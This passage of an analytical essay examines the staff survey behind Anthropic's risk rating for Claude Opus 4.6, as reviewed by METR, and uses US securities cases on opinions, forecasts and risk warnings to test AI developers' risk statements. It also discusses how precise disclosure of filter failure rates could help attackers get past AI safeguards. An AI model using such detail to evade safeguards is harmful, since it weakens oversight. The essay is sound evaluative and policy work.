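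METR's agreement in May suggests the rating was right, but it doesn't strengthen Anthropic's original argument, because the evidence from months of public use did not exist in February. Anthropic also had better evidence than it put in the report. In correspondence, it gave METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes and an analysis of how staff used the model, which METR found meaningfully reassuring. The system card mentions real research tasks that the model failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Other people can examine failed tasks, but the Risk Report's evidence table has no row for these.

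### How well do people judge what AI does for them?

METR's doubts about beliefs reported in surveys came partly from its own experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers to complete 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI tools on each task. Because the choice was random, a consistent difference in completion time between the two groups of tasks would reflect the tools rather than the difficulty of the work.

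Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers were experienced and were judging work they had just done, but they thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster. They got the direction of the effect wrong and overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

Later evidence suggests that the slowdown has ended. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, which eventually included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held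 back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

The finding about perception has held up better than the finding about slowdown. When the first trial came out, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust summary than "AI slows down developers".

The developers in the trial thought AI was more helpful than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overrated Opus 4.6, and their doubts about it should be more reassuring. So the trial isn't evidence that the survey missed a danger. But it does undermine the assumption that people who use AI every day know how much it helps them, and their estimates can be badly wrong in either direction.

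Anthropic's question was also harder than the one the developers got wrong, because staff had to forecast what the model could do with tools that did not yet exist. METR was especially skeptical that people could judge this for a model they hadn't used much. In the code-speed test, a different scaffold more than doubled the best result, and an employee who had only used the standard scaffold would have had little basis for predicting that.

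A later survey suggests how to ask such questions better. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a gap, because AI makes it tempting to do quick tasks that were not worth doing before. Anthropic's sixteen respondents had estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count these quick tasks at full value.

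Seven people in METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR acknowledges that they may have overcorrected.

METR still wants AI companies to run more surveys, because they are cheap and can address questions that tests cannot. It recommends carefully defining the quantity to be estimated, getting a large enough sample, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on individual workers. Even with these improvements, a survey would not be enough to rule out a dangerous capability.

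### The disputed sentence, taken apart

METR proposed making Anthropic's sentence more accurate by stating that one participant did not answer directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. This corrects the count but still omits what people said at first and whom the company contacted. A fuller version would report four things separately.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
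| Question | We asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "below 50%". |
| Count | Eleven chose the lowest answer. Three thought replacement was likely in that time, and two thought it was already possible. |
| Follow-up | We contacted only the five who had not chosen the lowest answer. Four then put the chance below 50%. One never answered the question directly. |
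| Inference | We judge that Opus 4.6 cannot yet do this job. The survey is weak support for that judgment and cannot show that the chance is very low. |

Anyone with the questionnaire, the responses and the messages could check the first three rows. The last row is a judgment, which a critic can dispute without accusing anyone of miscounting. How sixteen people answered is a matter of fact, though Anthropic's original sentence is easy to read as opinion because it is about what they "believed". Securities lawyers call a factual claim inside an opinion an embedded fact. The new version is several times longer, which is a drawback in a report of over a hundred pages, but this survey was the main support for one of the report's four ratings.

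Anthropic was more careful elsewhere. In the system card, it called its case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described itself as being in a "gray zone". It also prepared the written case on misaligned goals that would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold, and the model already had the required level of security. A mistake in the survey would therefore have had little effect on the safeguards. But in the Risk Report, Anthropic described the model as "far from" able to automate research in key fields. Automating a whole field is a higher bar than replacing one junior employee, so the two documents don't strictly conflict, but someone who read only the Risk Report would be more confident than the system card justifies.

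Anthropic also gave METR the survey questions and disclosed the missing answer. METR's updated review assumes that Anthropic will acknowledge the missing answer and restore the word "modest". On May 8, METR still expected those changes to appear in the public report, and it advised people to read the original review. Neither change addresses the answer options or the one-sided follow-up, because both are part of how Anthropic ran the survey.

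Anthropic had warned in the system card that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". As models get closer to the threshold, more employees will have good reason to answer "likely", and it will be harder to attribute their answers to misunderstanding the question.

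## When is a statement of opinion misleading in securities law?

Under US securities law, a company can mislead investors with an opinion it sincerely holds. The Supreme Court explained how in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a dispute over two sentences that began with "We believe". AI developers introduce many conclusions about risk with the same words, so the decision suggests a way to test those conclusions.

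The comparison to risk reports is an analogy. Omnicare sold pharmacy services, and the most useful later cases involve a drug and self-driving cars. Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) highlights three AI rulings, on GitLab, Tesla and General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise. None of them concerns a risk report, so we can only guess how a court would read one.

### Two sentences about obeying the law

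Omnicare was the largest provider of pharmacy services to nursing-home residents in the United States. In a registration statement for a sale of shares, it wrote that it believed its contracts and pharmacy practices were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws". It also wrote that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legally valid.

Omnicare placed warnings near these sentences, according to Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion for the Supreme Court of the United States, published in *United States Reports*. The company mentioned that several states had taken action against manufacturers for paying pharmacies, and that the federal government had "significant concerns" about some rebates.

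The federal government later sued Omnicare. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under Section 11, arguing that the company had taken illegal kickbacks and that its statements about compliance were therefore false. Because Section 11 does not require intent, the funds expressly gave up any allegation of fraud. They also alleged that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned of a "heightened risk" of liability over a contract.

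The trial court dismissed the case because the funds had not claimed that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it and held that an opinion could be a false statement simply because it was wrong. That conflicted with decisions of the Second Circuit and other courts, according to Winston & Strawn's *Unanimous Win for Winston Client Omnicare in Blockbuster Securities Act Case* (2015). Under the Second Circuit's *Fait v. Regions Financial* (2011), investors had to show both that the opinion was wrong and that the speaker had not believed it.

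The Supreme Court adopted neither position, holding that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that a company can still mislead people by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. All nine justices agreed to set aside the Sixth Circuit's judgment, and Winston & Strawn, which represented Omnicare, called the result a unanimous victory. But the majority also sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether Omnicare had left out something important.

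### Three ways to mislead with "we believe"

A statement of opinion is also a factual claim about what the speaker believes. Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available on the market." If a competitor has launched a sharper TV without her knowledge, her opinion is wrong, but she has told the truth about what she believes. Without "I believe", the same innocent mistake would be a false statement of fact. If she knows that a competitor's TV is sharper, her statement is false even with "I believe", because she doesn't hold that belief.

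In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a jury found that a company's directors did not hold the views they had expressed when asking shareholders for their votes. The Court held that directors can be liable for an insincere opinion if it also misleads readers about its subject. A director who thinks he is lying but happens to be right is not liable, since an accidentally correct statement is unlikely to harm anyone. In *Omnicare*, the Court extended that exception to Section 11.

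The second route to liability is a false statement of fact embedded in the opinion. Suppose the executive says she believes her TVs are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" that competitors cannot use. If there is no such patent, she has made a false statement of fact, even if she sincerely believes her TVs are the sharpest. The pension funds could not rely on this route or on insincerity, because Omnicare's two sentences were pure opinion and the funds accepted that the company believed them.

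The third route, omission, is the one the Court left open to the funds. A reader of "We believe our conduct is lawful" would normally assume the company had made some meaningful legal inquiry. If the company never asked a lawyer, the sentence can mislead even though the belief is genuine. It can also mislead if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if the company knew the federal government disagreed. The executive would have the same problem if she praised her TVs without looking at any competitor's specifications.

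The Court limited this route. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the doubt, even if the junior lawyer later proves right. Reasonable investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. An investor who sues must also identify a particular, material fact about what the company did or knew, not just say that the company lacked "reasonable grounds".

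Whether an opinion is misleading also depends on its context. Investors expect more care in a formal filing than in casual conversation, and they read each sentence together with the warnings around it. They also infer more from a specific opinion than from a vague one. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests that somebody has counted them, while "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand" suggests less checking.

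A company can avoid liability for an omission by disclosing the basis of its opinion or by making clear how tentative the opinion is. Omnicare had argued that liability for omissions would make companies stop publishing opinions. The Court doubted this, but it reasoned from sellers' incentives and cited no study of what companies do.

### Whose idea of an adequate inquiry?

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority about insincere opinions and false embedded facts but objected to its rule on omissions. He argued that a client who takes a lawyer's advice also relies on the lawyer's judgment of how much research the question needs. The advice therefore implies only that the lawyer did as much research as the lawyer thought adequate, even if the client, who is not an expert, would have expected more. Scalia worried that investors would attack every mistaken opinion by claiming that the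 work behind it was inadequate.

The majority replied that Congress had dropped the requirement of intent from Section 11, so liability depends on what a reasonable reader would understand. It also drew on older misrepresentation law, under which a speaker who knows much more than the listener implies, by giving an opinion, that facts justify it. An English judge had made this point in 1884, in a case about a property sale. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Court should have left the issue of omissions to the lower courts, because they had not yet considered it and the answer depends heavily on context.

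Scalia's objection is particularly relevant to AI risk reports. Lawyers roughly agree on what it takes to check whether a contract is legal, but AI developers and their critics have no comparable agreement on what it takes to conclude that a model poses a very low risk. Anthropic considered its evidence on automated research sufficient in February 2026, and METR considered it inadequate. On Scalia's view, Anthropic's honest belief in its evidence would settle whether the rating was misleading. Under the majority's approach, a court would have to decide what basis a reasonable reader expects for a "very low" rating, with little established practice to guide it.

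### The drug maker that stayed optimistic

The Second Circuit's *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig., AG Funds, L.P. v. Sanofi* (2016), usually called *Tongue v. Sanofi*, shows how much a company can leave out and still win. The case concerned Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug taken in two annual courses. The usual drugs are taken daily or weekly, so patients in a trial would soon work out which treatment they were getting. Genzyme, the drug's developer, therefore ran single-blind trials, in which either the patients or the investigators know who is getting which treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither group knows.

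The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had expressed doubts about this design since at least 2002. In 2010 it told Genzyme that the lack of blinding would cause "serious difficulties in interpreting the results". In 2011 it called the problem "a major concern". But it had also told the company that it might accept the design if the drug had "an extremely large effect", and it had let the final trials begin.

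Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011 and paid partly with contingent value rights, securities that would pay a dollar each if the FDA approved Lemtrada for multiple sclerosis by March 31, 2014. The offering documents drew on earlier Genzyme filings, one of which put the chance of approval by that date at 90%. Sanofi's chief executive told analysts that the trial data were "nothing short of stunning". None of these statements mentioned the FDA's warnings.

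In November 2013, the FDA published its reviewers' criticisms of the trials, and the price of the rights fell from $2.00 to $0.77. The price fell to $0.32 after the FDA rejected Lemtrada in December. The FDA approved the drug in November 2014 without new final-stage trials, too late for the payment. Investors sued. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Omnicare* (2016) recounts, the trial court dismissed their claims before the Supreme Court ruled, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal under the Supreme Court's new test.

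The appeal judges found no real conflict between the FDA's comments and Sanofi's optimism. According to Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Upholds Sanofi Dismissal Despite Omnicare*, they relied on the FDA's remark about a very large effect, and nobody disputed that the drug's effect was large. The investors would have liked to know about the comments, but the judges held that a company need not disclose every fact that counts against its opinion.

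The judges also thought these investors should have seen the risk themselves. Sanofi had disclosed that the trials were single-blind. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Second Circuit Addresses Scope of Opinion Liability* notes that the court also expected experienced pharmaceutical investors to know that the FDA prefers double-blind trials, and that a drug company and the FDA keep talking about whether the trials are good enough. Akin Gump quotes the court as writing that such investors "cannot claim surprise" when the FDA "meant what it said".

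That description may not have fit everyone who held the rights. Genzyme's shareholders had received one right for each share they owned, and the class action covered nearly everyone who bought rights over twenty months.

### Are readers of risk reports that expert?

Some readers of risk reports are experts. METR tests models professionally, and several of the people who comment on the reports have followed the subject for years. They know that a model can do better with better tools and that a test may be too easy to detect further progress. A developer could reasonably expect such readers to read "we believe the risk is very low" with those weaknesses in mind. A legislator, a journalist or a person living near a laboratory is less likely to do so.

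Expert readers of risk reports also have less information than Sanofi's investors did. Those investors knew the trial design, and the FDA had made its preference public, so they could infer that the FDA probably had doubts about Lemtrada. AI has no regulator with a similarly well-known preference about how to show that a model cannot automate research. METR also could not have used its expertise to work out that one participant in Anthropic's staff survey had never directly answered the key question, and learned this from Anthropic.

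A developer that relied on *Sanofi* would therefore have a good defense for leaving out limitations that specialists already know, if it wrote the report for specialists. The defense would be weaker for facts that only the developer knew. It would be weaker still if the developer had written the report for the public.

### Praise, technical terms and the Cruise case

Judges also dismiss many claims as puffery, which is praise too vague to be false. In March 2026, the car maker Stellantis and two former executives defeated an investor suit partly on this ground. Bloomberg Government's *Stellantis Beats Investor Suit Over Alleged Channel Stuffing* (2026) reports that the judge found most of the challenged statements to be "mere corporate puffery", forward-looking or irrelevant. The judge also held that the lead pension fund had not adequately alleged intent or recklessness. The claim about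 TV resolution in *Omnicare* was not puffery, because anyone can check it by comparing screens.

"Very low" is somewhere between these examples. Without a definition or a number, the phrase is hard to prove false. But Anthropic uses it as one grade on a scale, supports it with a long argument and changes the grade when the evidence changes, so a court could reasonably treat it as a real opinion, while "we take safety extremely seriously" would probably count as puffery.

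The Cruise decision shows that whether a statement is misleading can depend on a definition. General Motors owned most of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until one of its cars hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors claimed that GM, Cruise and their executives had exaggerated what the cars could do. On March 28, 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar decided which of these claims could go ahead. The ruling, published by FindLaw as *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, concerns Rule 10b-5, so the investors had to show scienter as well as falsity. It depends on what the statements meant and whether they were false, not on whether they were puffery.

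| What the defendants said | Did the investors give enough reason to think it false? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | No | The companies had repeatedly explained that this meant no safety driver in the car |
| "The human out of the loop" | Yes | An investor could take this to mean that no human helped at all |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Yes | A published engineering standard defines Level 4, and the cars allegedly fell short of it |
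| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | No | The investors gave no facts about how safely humans drive |

Under the standard, a Level 4 car must do all the driving itself in the conditions it is built for, and must stop safely when it cannot continue. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic. If so, the cars did not meet the definition. The remote help did not make "fully driverless" false, because Cruise had told the public about its remote operators and nobody was sitting behind the wheel.

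Liability required more than a false statement. The "Level 4" claim went ahead only against Cruise and two of its executives, who allegedly received regular reports on how often remote operators stepped in. Judge Kumar dismissed the claims against GM's executives and the former Cruise chief executive who had spoken of "the human out of the loop" because the investors had not shown that these executives knew or should have known of the problem. According to Alston & Bird (2025), another court dismissed similar claims against Tesla in 2024 because the investors lacked specific facts from the time to show that the technology could not do what the company described.

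The case against Cruise has not reached a verdict. At this stage, a judge assumes that the investors' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In February 2026, Judge Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to GM's lawyers (Paul, Weiss, *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action*, 2026). By June, investors were asking to proceed as a class (Kim, *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*, 2026).

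When a developer says its model is below a published capability threshold, outsiders can compare the claim with the definition, as they can with "Level 4", whereas "very low" alone gives them nothing to compare. This gives developers an awkward incentive to be vague, because the more informative statement is easier to attack. The treatment of "fully driverless" also suggests that a developer's own definitions would count. If a developer has clearly explained that "catastrophic" means a threat to humanity's existence, a reader could not easily complain that "very low catastrophic risk" overlooked an attack that might kill sixty people.

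### "We believe the risk is very low"

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence and a court applies the *Omnicare* test to it. The reader would need different evidence for each route.

| Route | What the reader would have to show |
|---|---|
| Insincere opinion | The people responsible for the sentence actually thought the risk was higher, and the sentence also misled readers about the risk |
| False embedded fact | A factual claim that the developer gave in support of the rating was untrue |
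| Misleading omission | The developer left out a specific fact about its inquiry or its knowledge, and that fact conflicts with what a reasonable reader would assume from the sentence |

In every case the error or omission would also have to be material. Under Rule 10b-5, the reader would have to prove scienter too.

Insincerity is hard to prove about a company because its staff may disagree. At Anthropic, the beliefs of the two people who approve each Risk Report would probably matter most. An engineer who privately thought the risk was "medium" would not make the company's statement insincere. Even if the approvers secretly doubted a "very low" rating, the exception from *Virginia Bankshares* means that a reader would also have to show the rating was wrong. The true level of risk can't be observed the way a TV's picture can, so the reader would have to argue that the evidence available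 at the time pointed to a higher risk.

On its own, the sentence is pure opinion with no embedded fact, like Omnicare's two sentences. If the developer adds a reason, such as "because our filters screened every conversation", the sentence contains a fact that can be checked. Someone could then use logs to show that the sentence was false, whatever the developer believed. Developers who explain their ratings therefore risk more corrections than those who don't, although an unexplained rating is easier to attack for what it omits.

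To prove a misleading omission, the reader might show that nobody had tested the model for the ability in question, or that the developer's own specialists had advised a higher rating. One poor test result among many good ones would not be enough, and neither would a single dissenting employee. A developer would have a weaker defense if it failed to disclose a serious split among senior staff. Anthropic disclosed such a split over its misalignment rating in August 2026.

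The bioweapon filters that Anthropic left off for contractors are a harder case. When the company published its February ratings, it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. A reader could argue that a rating for biological weapons implies that the company checked every place where many people use the models. It would not matter under Section 11 that the oversight was innocent, but under Rule 10b-5 the company would probably win unless the reader could show that it had been reckless.

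### The survey sentence

In support of its February rating of "very low" on automated research, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Despite the word "believed," this is an embedded fact. Anthropic was reporting the beliefs of sixteen employees as a survey result, and that result supports the rating in the same way that the patent supported the executive's praise of her TVs.

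This route requires a reader to show that the reported result was untrue. Anthropic had answers below 50% from fifteen people and no direct answer from the sixteenth, so it did not have the result it reported. Anthropic might reply that the sixteenth person may not have believed the model met the threshold either, in which case "none" would happen to be correct. The reader could then use the omission route, since anyone who reads "none of the participants" would assume that all of them had answered.

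Materiality would be the bigger obstacle, because fifteen out of fifteen with one unknown is not very different from sixteen out of sixteen, and METR did not expect the error to change the report's main conclusion. There is also little sign of scienter, because Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer.

The survey had worse problems than the count, especially the one-sided follow-up and the coarse answer options. These are facts about the company's inquiry, so they belong under the omission route, and they seem more likely than the missing answer to change a reader's mind. But Anthropic had published them in the system card, and the Risk Report referred readers there. After *Sanofi*, a court might well expect an expert to follow that reference, but it could hardly expect readers to check the word "none" there when they had no reason to doubt it.

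## What protection do forecasts and warnings get, and when do they lose it?

Publishing a forecast is riskier for a company than publishing a sales figure, because events may prove the forecast wrong however carefully the company made it. US law still encourages companies to share projections "without fear of open-ended liability", a phrase quoted in Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). In return, a company usually has to publish warnings of what could go wrong. In several recent cases, investors have argued that the warning was itself misleading because it described something as possible when it had already happened.

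AI developers publish both forecasts, such as "We expect our next model to stay below the threshold," and warnings, such as "our safeguards could fail."

### A casino and its bondholders

In 1988, a partnership controlled by Donald Trump sold $675 million of bonds to finish building the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, the partnership said it believed the casino would earn enough to cover all its debt payments. The casino opened in 1990 and soon could not pay, so the bondholders sued.

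The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the bondholders in 1993. The same prospectus had warned that the partnership had borrowed heavily and that the Taj Mahal had no operating history, would be the largest casino in the city, and might not earn enough to pay the bondholders. The judges held that a reasonable investor who read the optimistic sentence together with these warnings would not have been misled in any important way.

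Lawyers call this rule the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. The Third Circuit required the warnings to be substantive and tailored to the forecast in dispute, so a general disclaimer that an investment is risky is usually not enough. The doctrine covers only statements about the future. A company that misstates how much it owes today cannot cure the error by warning that its debts may rise.

### What Congress added in 1995

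In December 1995, Congress wrote much of this idea into law as a safe harbor, a rule that shields a defined kind of statement from liability if the speaker meets stated conditions. Congress added nearly identical versions to the two main securities statutes, and the U.S. Code titles both versions *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. The safe harbor covers companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and people who speak for them. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own cases.

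A company can get this protection by identifying a statement as forward-looking and accompanying it with "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could make the results differ materially from the forecast.

A forecast with poor warnings is still protected unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading. If the speaker is a company, the investor must prove that an executive officer who made or approved the statement knew this. Recklessness, which is enough for most fraud claims, is not enough here. Immaterial forecasts are also protected.

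Any one of these is sufficient, so the statute, read literally, protects a company with excellent warnings even if its chief executive knew that the forecast was false. The Second Circuit noted this problem in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010) and invited Congress to clarify whether a company could rely on warnings that left out a major risk it knew about, but Congress has not done so.

The statutory definition of a forward-looking statement mostly concerns business. It covers financial projections, management's plans and objectives for future operations, statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. A developer's plan to release a model with certain filters would fit this definition. A prediction that no model will be able to design a new pathogen before 2029 fits less well because it concerns a scientific capability. A lawyer could still present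 it as an assumption behind a product plan. The definition also includes an outside reviewer's report on a company's forecast, if the company retained the reviewer.

The statute imposes no duty to update a forecast. If a company predicts in February that something will not happen this year and changes its mind in June, the safe harbor does not require it to tell anyone.

### Who cannot use the safe harbor

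Congress left out many situations in which it thought investors needed more protection.

| Basis of the exclusion | Forecasts that get no statutory protection |
|---|---|
| The company's record | Those of a company that, in the previous three years, had certain criminal convictions or came under an order for securities fraud |
| The kind of company | Those of penny-stock issuers and investment companies, and those tied to offerings by blank check companies, partnerships or limited liability companies |
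| The transaction | Those made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a tender offer, a rollup (a merger of partnerships) or a buyout that takes a company private |
| The document | Those in financial statements that follow standard accounting principles, and those in the reports that large shareholders must file |

An AI developer selling shares to the public for the first time therefore cannot use the statute to defend the forecasts in its prospectus, though it can still rely on the rule from the casino case. Companies tend to leave these forecasts out. Sidley Austin's *IPO Modernization* (2026), a letter to the SEC from a law firm that advises on IPOs, describes how companies and their underwriters "scrub" forward-looking financial information from their investor presentations.

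The IPO exclusion was still in force when Sidley Austin wrote on July 30, 2026, although the SEC had spent much of the year planning to make going public easier. In May, SEC chairman Paul Atkins presented proposals to simplify public offerings but left broader reform of disclosure rules for later (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*). A week later, he asked the SEC's staff for recommendations on the IPO process, according to *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization* (2026). The disclosure changes that the SEC (2026) proposed in November concern executive and director pay.

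Sidley Austin treats the exclusion as a matter for Congress and asks the SEC to support changing the statute. But the U.S. Code lets the SEC make exceptions to the exclusions through rules and orders, so the SEC can apparently narrow the list itself. It can also exclude more companies, as it did in January 2024 when it widened the definition of "blank check company" and so took the safe harbor away from special-purpose acquisition companies, which are shells that raise money to buy a business.

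### How specific does a warning have to be?

In late 2001, the medical-products company Baxter International told investors that it expected strong growth in sales and earnings and at least $500 million of operating cash flow in 2002. Its results in July 2002 were disappointing, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Baxter had published a list of warnings specific to its industry. Investors alleged that the list left out problems Baxter already knew about, including a sterility failure that forced it to destroy several batches of a major product.

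In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the Seventh Circuit refused to dismiss the investors' lawsuit. The judges required Baxter to have named the main risks it faced when it made the forecast, but not to have predicted the exact cause of its bad results. They could not tell whether Baxter had named those risks until the investors had seen internal documents. They also noted that Baxter's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed.

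Companies had reason to dislike this decision, because a safe harbor is much less useful to them if they must first hand over years of email. A 2007 article from Paul Weiss says some commentators worried that companies would become less willing to make forecasts. Its author had expected judges to read *Asher* narrowly, and reported that the feared collapse of the safe harbor had not happened.

*Slayton* shows that a company can win even when its warnings are weak. American Express lost $182 million on high-yield bonds in early 2001 and wrote in May that it expected "substantially lower" losses for the rest of the year. In July it announced a charge of $826 million. It had warned of possible deterioration in the high-yield sector, but the Second Circuit found this warning too vague, especially because the company kept repeating it as its position got worse. American Express still won because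 the investors had not adequately alleged that its executives actually knew the forecast was false. Surviving a lawsuit is therefore poor evidence that a company's warnings helped its readers.

The law firm Katten surveyed more recent rulings in June 2026. In one, from April, a judge dismissed a suit against the database company MongoDB because its warnings had named the product, Atlas, and described how customers might use it more slowly than the company expected. Katten thought a warning that "consumer demand may fall" would probably not have been enough, since it applies to nearly every business.

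A warning can also name the right risk but omit its size. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, warned that its profit margins would fall as it sold more sensors for driver-assistance systems and relatively fewer for driverless cars. It explained that the driver-assistance sensors sold for much less. In February 2026, a judge let investors' claims proceed because Hesai had not disclosed how large the gap between the two margins already was. A risk report would have the same problem if a developer warned that its filters "may be less effective in some languages" when its own tests showed that they missed 3% of dangerous requests in English and 40% in Bengali (invented figures). Readers could not tell from that warning how large the difference was.

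In a 2024 case over a hack of the software company SolarWinds, a New York judge wrote that the law does not demand "maximum specificity" in warnings, partly because detailed warnings can help attackers. Detail can also create a false impression. In an earlier example the judge quoted, a company that warns the price of its main input "may rise above $5" next quarter implies that the price is below $5 now, while "input prices may rise" implies very little about the present.

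The point about attackers applies fairly strongly to AI safeguards, since a precise account of which requests get past a filter would help anyone trying to get past it. But this is a better reason to withhold the method of attack than the filter's failure rate. A developer can publish a 40% miss rate without publishing the requests, although naming the language they were written in would give attackers some help.

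### When one sentence covers today and tomorrow

Companies often describe the present and predict the future in the same statement. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), a maker of network equipment had told investors that sales of its main product were "still going strong". The Seventh Circuit read this as both a claim that sales were currently strong and a prediction that they would stay strong for at least a while. The safe harbor could protect the prediction but not the claim about current sales.

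Some phrases that sound like statements about the present add almost nothing to a forecast. In 2017, Tesla said its preparations were "on track" to support production of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it fell far short. The Ninth Circuit held in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021) that the safe harbor covered "on track", because anyone who announces a goal implies that it looks achievable under current circumstances. The safe harbor would not have covered a concrete claim about what Tesla had already built or installed.

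A developer that writes "we are on track to filter every service by March" has therefore said little more than "we plan to". If it writes "we have installed the filter on nine of our ten services and are on track to finish by March", the first half describes what it has already done, which someone can check against records. This version is more useful to readers, but it can also be wrong in more ways.

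### "Could", when it already has

A warning can mislead if it understates a danger the speaker knows about. A federal judge in New York compared this kind of warning to telling a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead, while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, are the most willing to apply this idea to corporate warnings.

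In March 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed the private profile data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers over three years. An internal memo warned senior executives that disclosure would draw immediate attention from regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in its annual report that privacy failures could harm the business. In its next two quarterly reports, it told them that its risks had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October.

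The Ninth Circuit ruled in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that investors could sue over Alphabet's warnings, which would have led a reader to think that privacy failures had not yet happened. Google had fixed a privacy flaw before the quarterly reports came out, but the judges did not accept that the repair made the flaw immaterial.

*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders might improperly obtain user data and that this could damage its reputation. Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook's reputation had not yet suffered much, so the company argued that the harm was still in the future. The majority disagreed because the improper access was itself one of the risks in the warning and had already happened. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case in November 2024 but dismissed it that month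 without ruling on it.

Two later appeals reached the same result. In 2025, the Second Circuit revived claims against the exercise-bike maker Peloton, which had warned that it might end up with excess inventory when, according to the investors, it already had too much and was selling at a discount. In February 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Construction Laborers Pension Trust v. Funko*, a case about a maker of collectible figures. According to Katten, Funko had repeatedly warned that problems with its inventory, warehouse and computer systems could occur while, the investors alleged, they were already occurring. The judges held that the safe harbor did not apply, because a warning about what might happen contains an "implicit assertion" that it hasn't happened yet. That assertion is about the present, so the same rule applies to it as to "still going strong".

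These are all rulings on whether a case can go forward, so the allegations may still turn out to be wrong. Not every court agrees with the approach. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit held that the purpose of risk warnings is to tell investors "what harms may come to their investment," not to educate them about present harms. Bloomberg Law's *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* takes the same side and calls the Grand Canyon comparison a misreading of what the warnings are for.

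Both camps are partly right about how people read the word "could". If a bank writes that borrowers could default, readers don't conclude that none ever has. But "could" implies much more strongly that something hasn't happened when the event is rare and serious, and when outsiders couldn't know about it. Readers of "our safeguards could fail" probably assume that a filter occasionally lets a bad request through, not that it had been off for eleven months, as Anthropic's bioweapon filters were on its contractors' platforms.

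### Saying nothing at all

A company might conclude that giving no warning is safest. The Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) made that choice more attractive under Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud.

Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored fuel oil, some of it high in sulfur. In 2016, the United Nations shipping agency adopted a strict limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were using less of its storage, and the shares fell 41%. Investors argued that SEC rules required companies to discuss known trends like this one, and that Macquarie's silence was therefore a form of fraud.

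The justices unanimously rejected that argument. The part of Rule 10b-5 at issue covers false statements and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. It does not cover a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing on the subject, even if another rule required disclosure. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake, which is a pure omission if he doesn't mention it to his parents and a half-truth if he tells them he had dessert.

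The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out information that SEC rules require, and under Section 11 investors can sue if a registration statement omits a required fact. But in an ordinary fraud suit, a company that discusses a danger incompletely is worse off than one that never mentions it.

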